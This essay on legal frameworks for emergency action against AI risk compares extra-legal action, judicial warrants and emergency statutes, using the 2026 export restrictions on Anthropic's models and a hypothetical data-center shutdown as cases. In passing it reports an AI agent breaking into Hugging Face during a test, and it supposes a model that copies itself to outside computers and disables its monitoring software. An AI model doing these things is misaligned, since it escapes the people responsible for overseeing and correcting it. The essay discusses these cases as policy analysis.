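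The government has two reasonable replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, so access may eventually transfer much of the technology. But the same reasoning would cover finished programs, from which engineers can reconstruct source code, and the rules exclude finished programs from this kind of export. The second is that individual answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items, such as hacking tools. That might justify controlling certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves.

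Two other facts weaken the government's case. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied to foreigners from all countries, including close allies.

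Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal basis plausible, and a court might have deferred to the department on national security. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court, so a challenger would probably have to show that Lutnick had exceeded the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. A software company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, but the restrictions ended a week later, so judges may never decide whether they were lawful.

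### How the order compares with the three designs

The order was accommodation in Gross's sense. Lutnick claimed a power under an existing statute and applied it to something new. Congress had given the department general authority in 2018, but no judge or legislator approved this order in advance. Dershowitz's proposal would require a judge's approval.

The order doesn't fit the Extra-Legal Measures model either. If the critics are right, it was illegal, but Lutnick never admitted this. He also did not publish the letter, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. In that respect he was less open than Lincoln, who explained his suspension of habeas corpus to Congress.

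The restrictions also did not rest on a declared emergency, so Trump did not have to proclaim anything or report to Congress, and they had no expiry date. They ended because Anthropic and the department reached an understanding. Anthropic had some legal protection, since it could apply for a license or sue, but it had to answer a charge that the government had not fully described. That is close to what Dyzenhaus calls a grey hole, though the injury was commercial and the company had the money and lawyers to defend itself.

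Congress did not ratify the June order, but a later secretary could still cite the order, and Congress's failure to object, as evidence that Congress accepts such orders. The department's power to treat disclosure to a foreigner as an export already rests partly on Congress having long gone along with it.

The order would be a poor precedent for handling a danger that came from the model itself, because it left Anthropic free to continue training and, once it could identify its users, to sell both models to Americans. Keeping foreigners away from a system that might escape human control would not make Americans safer.

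### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has the clearest power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. The Commission can also demand documents and test the model itself, and it can require safety measures if its tests give "serious and substantiated" grounds for concern about large-scale risks. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger.

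The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

This is an ordinary regulatory power, not an emergency one, so the Commission doesn't have to declare a crisis to use it, and it does not expire. It is also closer to the danger that worries people like Yudkowsky, because the risks it covers include loss of human control over a model. But the law mainly concerns models that developers put on the European market. It generally exempts research and development before release, and it leaves military uses to national governments. The Commission could therefore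 take a dangerous chatbot off the European market, but it could not order a company in California to stop training a new model.

### American federal and state powers

The Defense Production Act is the main American statute for directing industry in a crisis, and Congress has to renew most of it periodically. It lets the president require companies to give defense orders priority, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and collect information about industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the most capable models share their safety test results with the government before release. Trump repealed that order on his first day back in office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). A president who wanted to halt a training run could argue that computing power is a scarce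 resource that he may allocate elsewhere, as officials did when they limited civilian use of steel, copper and aluminum during the Korean War. But the law is meant to increase production for defense, and no court has ruled on whether a president can use it to stop a company from producing something.

Emergency sanctions powers are even less suited to emergency measures against AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump used for his tariffs, covers some services as well as goods. But Congress barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", and an AI model's answers may well count as those.

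On June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order's testing section expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing". The order did not change the department's separate powers over exports, so Lutnick was still able to require a license that month.

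Informal pressure may matter as much as formal powers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI could refuse, but the government had just restricted the models of its competitor Anthropic. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's approach as a "de facto" licensing system under an unpublished framework. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) similarly objected that the June 2 order rested on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking. Voluntary arrangements also leave little for a court to review or a legislature to renew.

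State governors have broad emergency powers, but nobody wrote them with AI in mind. In California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, the governor can proclaim an emergency over conditions of extreme peril, and the statute lists cyberterrorism as an example. An AI system attacking the state's power grid would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a dangerous training run would if it had not yet harmed anyone. Once the governor has proclaimed an emergency, he may commandeer private property if the state pays for it. The legislature can end the emergency by a vote of both houses, and the governor has no authority over a data center in Texas or Virginia.

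California also has a law about the most advanced models. Since January 2026, their developers have had to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law does not let the Office of Emergency Services shut a model down. An earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

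### Bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give the federal government express power to shut down AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most expensive and profitable systems to keep the ability to stop them and to report dangerous incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

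Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill might not have covered that break-in, which began in an internal test with an unreleased model, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. Because of the second limit, it would also do little about a system that became dangerous during training.

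Anthropic has been promoting a draft bill that resembles Dershowitz's warrants more closely. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that independent evaluators would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if a model posed a serious risk of biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The risk would have to involve more than 50 people killed or injured, or a billion dollars in damage. The department would present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. No other agency could do so. The bill would have protected Anthropic from an order like Lutnick's, which is presumably part of its appeal to the company. It would also give the government the clear legal basis it lacked in June.

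Other lawmakers want broader rules. In September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone who develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. On September 16 the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when they could justify using it.

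Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026, and no declaration of a national emergency over AI itself was publicly known. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the end of November. Democrats won both houses in that month's elections, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will keep the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

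On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, or until about the beginning of February 2027. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the task force will suggest how to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities". If it goes no further than that, a president facing a dangerous model would still have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for exports, defense production and wartime communications.

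## Which design would better contain drastic measures against AI risk

Gross, Dershowitz and Ackerman wrote about war and terrorism, and they might not accept conclusions drawn from applying their designs to AI. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, experts disagree about how likely one is, and officials who prevent one may never be able to prove that it was coming. This is mainly a problem for Gross's model, in which the public judges officials afterward. The danger could also last for decades, which is mainly a problem for legal emergency powers, because most emergency laws are designed for temporary dangers.

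### Judging a catastrophe that did not happen

Ratification works best when people can look back and see what an official saved them from. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, argues that they cannot do this with forecast dangers. If a government acts on a forecast and succeeds, the disaster never happens, so nobody observes the emergency that would have made its actions legitimate. Nearly all earlier theories of crisis government, he writes, deal with threats that are imminent or already present, and they justify drastic action by the approval people give after it has stopped a danger they could observe. Slate's alternative is a theory of when governments may act on foresight, drawn from the Talmud's discussion of how to prevent a civilization-scale catastrophe.

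Ackerman's plan illustrates Slate's worry. It allows an emergency to be declared only after an attack has killed many civilians. This makes sense for terrorism, but it is useless if the first successful attack by an uncontrolled AI system leaves no chance to respond. Smaller incidents might come first and trigger the emergency powers, but nobody can count on that.

Slate's paradox also weakens deterrence in Gross's model. Suppose officials shut down an AI system and no disaster follows. They may have prevented one or reacted to a false alarm. Voters can't tell which, so they will tend to approve both kinds of shutdown or condemn both. In the earlier example of an official's expected penalty, the threat of punishment made him more careful only if the public forgave justified acts more often than mistaken ones.

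Officials who shut down an existing AI system can leave a good deal of evidence. Investigators can read the system's activity logs and run a stored copy on isolated computers to see whether it does what the officials feared. Halting a training run leaves much less evidence, because the dangerous model never existed. The public can then judge only whether the forecast was reasonable, as Jefferson thought citizens should, and to do that it needs a record that officials made before they acted. The New Zealand judges made this kind of judgment when they called the lockdown justified without knowing how many people would have died otherwise.

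### Officials whom no penalty deters

Gross expects the risk of punishment to make officials hesitate, but an official who sincerely believes that AI may cause human extinction has little reason to hesitate. If she thinks that breaking the law would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, she would save, on average, about 80 million of the eight billion people alive today, which to her would outweigh any prison sentence. Scarry's argument about torture also fails here. Scarry thought that fear of prison would make an interrogator examine his own certainty, but this official would accept prison for a one-point reduction in the risk, so she would act without being certain.

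Gross could answer that an official this certain would also ignore the limits in an emergency statute. He would be right, so personal penalties cannot be the main safeguard in any of the designs. They still deter the lawyers, police and engineers she needs to close a data center, most of whom will not share her certainty and will want to avoid prison.

Ratification also comes too late for measures that nobody can undo. A court can order power restored to a data center, but it cannot rebuild one that the air force has bombed or recover a model that officials have deleted. Gross faces the same objection over torture. With AI, officials often have a reversible option, such as disconnecting the computers and keeping the data, and an official who chose an irreversible one would struggle to justify it. But that justification would come after the damage, which a rule requiring permission for irreversible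 measures could prevent.

The model also assumes that the lawbreaker and the people he affects belong to the same public. That would not be true if an American company disabled its rivals' computers around the world. The company's directors could face trial in the countries they harmed, but only if they traveled there or their own government handed them over. Legal emergency powers have the same problem, since foreigners have no say in a statute passed in Washington either.

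### An emergency that may not end

Emergency laws depend on the emergency ending. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who formerly worked on national security at the Justice Department, argues that presidents' emergency powers have been tolerable because emergencies were rare and temporary. He says AI will make the threat permanent by giving hostile governments and other attackers a lasting advantage. He imagines a foreign attack on the power grid that is over in 48 hours, but the surveillance the president ordered in response stays in place, and each later emergency adds to it.

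The philosopher Schmidtz notes that people now sometimes use the word "emergency" for a chronic problem, one that needs long-term care more than first aid. This suggests that the best answer to Rozenshtein's worry is for governments to handle the lasting danger with ordinary laws, such as the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, and save emergency powers for particular incidents. Ackerman's rising majorities would encourage this, since a government that cannot keep winning 80% of the votes has to pass an ordinary law instead. His plan would work poorly for the lasting danger itself, because a vote every two months means 180 votes over thirty years. Even if each had a 98% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would pass is under 3%.

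Secrecy makes it harder for courts to check the government, and AI adds to the problem. Nobody can fully explain why an AI system reached a decision, and secrecy rules then hide the system from Congress, the courts and the public. Rozenshtein calls this a "double black box," a phrase he borrows from the law professor Ashley Deeks. If officials rely on such a system to detect threats, a judge may have to review a warning that even they do not understand. But the government's evidence is easier to contest in a dispute over an AI model than in a terrorism case, because the government's opponent is usually the company that built the model. The company knows more about the model than the government does and can hire experts, while a suspected terrorist in a military prison has no such knowledge or help. However, the company also has a financial reason to play down the danger.

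Rozenshtein also expects AI to strengthen the presidency. Federal agencies have always been hard to control because millions of employees make decisions that no president can supervise. AI systems could apply the president's preferences to each of those decisions. They could also detect every violation of a law, so prosecutors would no longer need to choose their cases. And they could send each citizen a different version of the government's message. Courts, he says, usually defer to the president in emergencies, although he acknowledges exceptions such as the steel seizure case. Another exception came four months after his lecture, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs.

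If Rozenshtein is right, Gross's model is weakened at least as much as legal powers are. It relies on voters who know what happened, but a government that floods the country with persuasive messages could win ratification for almost anything. It also relies on subordinates who might refuse an illegal order or later testify about it. Daschner's department heads objected to his order to hurt Gäfgen, but software carrying out an order will object only if someone has designed it to.

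Finally, existing statutes may not fit an AI emergency. Lutnick's order of June 2026 stretched an export law to cover a suspected software weakness. Legislators can list the most likely responses even if, as Schmitt would say, they can't foresee the next danger. Most of the measures people now propose against AI are familiar, such as withdrawing a model or disconnecting a data center. Congress could authorize some of them, with limits, before an emergency.

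### What an unlawful act leaves behind

The best argument for Gross's model is still that it avoids setting legal precedents. If officials close a data center illegally and Congress forgives them, the next official who wants to close one has no statute to rely on. Gross finds a similar idea in Maimonides, the medieval Jewish jurist. Maimonides allowed a court to impose punishments beyond what the Torah permits if the times required it, but only temporarily and never as a precedent for later generations.

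This matters more for AI than for most dangers, because a law passed in fear of extinction could authorize very intrusive measures and stay in force for decades. The argument for breaking the law and answering for it afterward is strongest for a single shutdown. It is weaker for a monitoring system, because the equipment remains after the official has confessed. Congress may then find it easier to legalize the system than to dismantle it, as it did with warrantless surveillance.

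### The unilateralist's curse

Under Gross's model, anyone in a position to act must decide alone whether the danger is grave enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this goes wrong even if everyone means well. Suppose that several people could each take a step that would affect all of them, and each estimates, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, most of them will see this and hold back, but it will be taken if even one of them is too optimistic. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that one of them will. The paper's historical example is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but he was the one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm, and their descendants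 destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose thirty officials, governments and companies could each take some drastic step against AI, and each has a 2% chance of taking it wrongly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Now suppose each must first convince an independent reviewer, who stops nine out of ten such errors. Each one's chance of acting wrongly falls to 0.2%, and the chance that at least one does falls to 1 − 0.998^30, or about 6%.

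The formula assumes that the thirty make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same intelligence report and reacted to it in the same way, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a wrongful act would be only 2%. The reviewer's value also depends on independence, because a judge who sees only the official's own evidence will tend to repeat the official's mistakes. If the reviewer stops only one error in five, the chance of at least one wrongful act is still about 38%.

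Reviewers can also make mistakes by blocking justified measures. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block a step, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If five reviewers each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a justified shutdown, and any of them could block it, it would be blocked about 41% of the time. One good reviewer is therefore better than a long chain of approvals.

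Officials can also correct for the curse without a reviewer. An official can ask what it would mean if she were the only one of thirty who thought the step necessary. If the others have seen the same evidence, the most likely explanation is that she is wrong. But in an emergency she may know something they do not, and then she can infer very little from their inaction. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several other remedies, including a vote among those able to act and deference to existing laws. They concede that deferring to national laws can recreate the problem between countries, since the country with the most favorable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

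They also concede that history does not clearly support discouraging people from acting alone. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to the papers presumably thought they shouldn't be leaked. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, builds on this concession. However, people may remember the successes better than the failures. The cases also mostly involve publishing ideas or information, and a society can tolerate mistakes in publishing more easily than mistaken airstrikes.

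The unilateralist's curse also applies to the companies that build AI. If thirty developers can each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. This is a good reason to give governments some legal power over releases, but the curse applies equally to officials who want to use that power.

### Closing a data center on disputed evidence

Suppose a company is training a new AI model at a data center in Virginia. A government laboratory that monitors the training reports that the model seems to be copying itself to outside computers. The laboratory estimates a one in five chance that the model will escape within a day. The company's engineers blame a faulty test program and put the chance at one in a thousand. The secretary of homeland security wants to cut the power, but several hospitals also rent computers in the building, so a shutdown would delay treatment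 for some patients.

| Question | Breaking the law openly | Judge's warrant | Emergency statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there is an emergency? | The secretary | A judge | The official whom the statute names |
| When does someone else check the decision? | Afterward | Beforehand | Mostly afterward |
| Is the shutdown lawful? | No, unless Congress later legalizes it | Yes, within the warrant's terms | Yes, within the statute's terms |
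| How does it end? | No set date | When the warrant expires | On an expiry date, by a vote or by a court order |

Under Gross's model, the secretary sends officers to cut the power that night and announces the next morning that she broke the law. The company sues, and a court might order the power restored within days. Congress holds hearings, but since no model has escaped, each side says events have proved it right. If investigators can examine the model, Congress may learn who was closer to the truth. The secretary could lose her job or go to prison, but if she believed the laboratory, neither prospect would have stopped her. The hospitals and their patients can sue her. Her successor gains no new power.

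A warrant works much better here than in a torture case. Closing a building doesn't violate anyone's body or dignity, so the moral objections to Dershowitz's proposal mostly disappear. The practical objections also weaken. The company can join a hearing by video within the hour, so the judge hears both sides. The harm from closing a data center also builds up day by day, as with a wiretap, so later reviews can still prevent most of it. A judge can limit the harm from a mistaken order by closing the data center for only three days, and can require the officers to protect the hospitals' systems and preserve the evidence. The judge can then hear the case again once specialists have examined the logs.

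The judge still needs a standard of proof. If she may act only when an escape is more likely than not, she has to refuse even on the laboratory's estimate. If she instead multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake, she will approve nearly anything. If an escape were certain to cause extinction, the company's figure of one in a thousand would mean eight million expected deaths. A better statute would list specific warning signs, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers or disables the software that monitors it. The judge would then have to decide whether one of them had probably occurred, which is the kind of factual question courts are used to. The list would miss dangers that nobody had thought of.

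An emergency statute lets the secretary act at once, which matters if the model might escape before a judge can be reached. But if the law sets no early deadline, the closure can last until the company accepts the government's terms, much as Lutnick's order ended through an understanding with Anthropic. The secretary may also use the power against other data centers, including those of companies the president dislikes.

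### The case for stronger preventive powers

All three designs try to limit drastic measures, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse, has also made the best-known argument that governments may need much stronger powers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that bans on research would fail because others would rediscover the method, and sooner or later someone would use it.

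He hypothesizes that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He argues that the present world is vulnerable because states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

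Punishment does not deter those people, even when they are certain to be caught, so Bostrom thinks states might need to stop them before they act. For the worst technologies, everyone might have to wear a device with cameras and microphones that AI would monitor in real time. Such a system might have to exist before the technology does, because building it afterward could take too long. He also thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

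Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false. He also lists the dangers of the remedy. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says the strength of the reason for accepting these powers is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But the powers would be dangerous whether or not the urn contains a black ball, so even a fairly high probability might not justify them.

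None of the three designs suits a system like this. It has to operate before an emergency and continue for as long as the technology remains dangerous, so any country that wanted one would need a permanent law and permanent supervision. For AI, a narrower approach may be enough for now. The most advanced models need large data centers, which governments can watch much more easily than they can watch every citizen. If dangerous models come to run on ordinary laptops, this approach will fail, and Bostrom's argument will become harder to dismiss.

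Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, argues that global threats do not require global government. In his view, nation-states answer to their citizens more directly than international bodies do, and a world government with modern technology and a mission to save humanity would threaten humanity's future more than any single state. He also values redundancy, since separate countries do not all depend on one plan. That is a good argument about policies each country can try at home but a poor one about actions a single country can impose on everyone, where the unilateralist's curse means that having more independent actors increases the danger.

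### Whether voters should have the last word

Gross gives the final decision to the public, and Ackerman gives it to elected legislators. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk. Most voters know little about politics, because learning more takes time and one vote rarely changes anything. For similar reasons, they have little incentive to correct their biases. Politicians who want to be re-elected favor benefits voters will see soon, whereas existential risks tend to be complex, unlikely in any given year and far off.

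The article is about John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons answer that these people would also care greatly about humanity's survival, and so would have some reason to allow experiments with other political systems. They do not claim to know which system would be safest, and they do not rule out democracy. They accept that today's democracies arguably perform better than today's non-democracies.

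Their argument raises a difficulty for Gross, because voters who do not understand AI could punish an official who was right or reward one who panicked. But voters do not need to estimate the chance of extinction to judge whether an official lied, ignored a judge or closed a competitor's business as a favor. Control by voters is valuable mainly because it restrains such abuse, and the article does not show that an unelected government would restrain it better. Porter and Gibbons also count permanent, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, and a government that nobody can remove could bring about such oppression while trying to prevent extinction.

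Their proposed experiments would give only indirect evidence because, as they point out, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system handles it best. A country that gave up elections for an experiment might also be unable to end it. Expert bodies that advise or check elected officials carry much less risk, because voters can still remove the officials and legislators can abolish the bodies.

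### A combined design

The two designs can be combined, because their weaknesses differ. The prospect of later judgment cannot stop an official who does not fear punishment, but requiring a judge's approval first or physically restricting access can. Legal emergency powers can outlast the danger, but an expiry date and an inquiry make that less likely. A reasonable combination would have five parts.

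1. Congress would pass a narrow statute before any emergency. It would allow officials to disconnect a named AI system or the building that houses it after one of the listed warning signs, and would require them to preserve all the data. Officials could not delete models, arrest people or censor anyone under this law.
2. A judge from a standing panel, with technical staff who do not work for the government's security agencies, would have to approve each closure. If the official could not reach a judge within an hour, she could act alone for up to 24 hours.
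3. Each closure would end after three days unless the judge extended it following a full hearing. After sixty days the government would need a vote of Congress for that particular closure.
4. An independent inquiry would follow every use of the power, and it would publish its findings within six months. It would also examine applications that the judge had refused.
5. Officials who stayed within the statute would have legal protection. Those who went beyond it would face ordinary lawsuits and prosecution, with no promise of indemnity.

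The time limits are only examples. In the Virginia case, the judge would hear the laboratory and the company at about seven o'clock and could order the power cut by eight. The specialists would then have three days to determine whether a test program had caused the copying. If it had, the data center would reopen, the government would compensate the company and the hospitals, and the inquiry would examine why the laboratory had been so confident.

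The inquiry partly answers Slate's paradox. Although it cannot observe a disaster that did not happen, it can compare what officials knew with what they claimed and report what the preserved model did when specialists tested it. Its findings would also give voters better information than two competing press conferences would. The second decision-maker addresses the unilateralist's curse, and the judge has her own technical staff so that she does not simply repeat the official's errors.

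Keeping officials personally liable preserves the most useful part of Gross's model. An official who faced a danger that the statute didn't cover could still break the law, admit it and ask the public to forgive her. She would have to explain why the lawful procedure was not enough, which would be harder than justifying her actions if no procedure existed. Congress could forgive her, but it should not be able to take away her victims' claims. The statute should contain nothing that encourages officials to break the law.

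The combined design should contain drastic measures better than open lawbreaking alone, because it can stop a mistaken official before she acts and end a mistaken measure within days. This judgment rests on reasoning and on evidence from other kinds of emergency, since nobody has tried such a statute against AI. The design also has a drawback that Gross would stress: once the power to close data centers exists, officials will be tempted to use it more often, and each request will seem more ordinary than the last. A sunset clause on the statute would force Congress to reconsider, but legislators may make a temporary power permanent, as France's did.

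Vermeule's objection to Ackerman also applies here, since a frightened Congress could widen the power by an ordinary majority. And if the president gave the order, an injunction against the officials who carry it out would be a more reliable remedy than personal liability, because the president is largely immune from prosecution.

The design would fail if an AI system could do its damage in minutes, because neither a judge nor the secretary could respond that fast. Developers would need automatic controls that stop a system when it shows one of the warning signs, and a person would decide afterward whether to restart it. A false alarm would then waste some computing time, and the sudden stop could harm hospitals and other customers who depend on the same machines.
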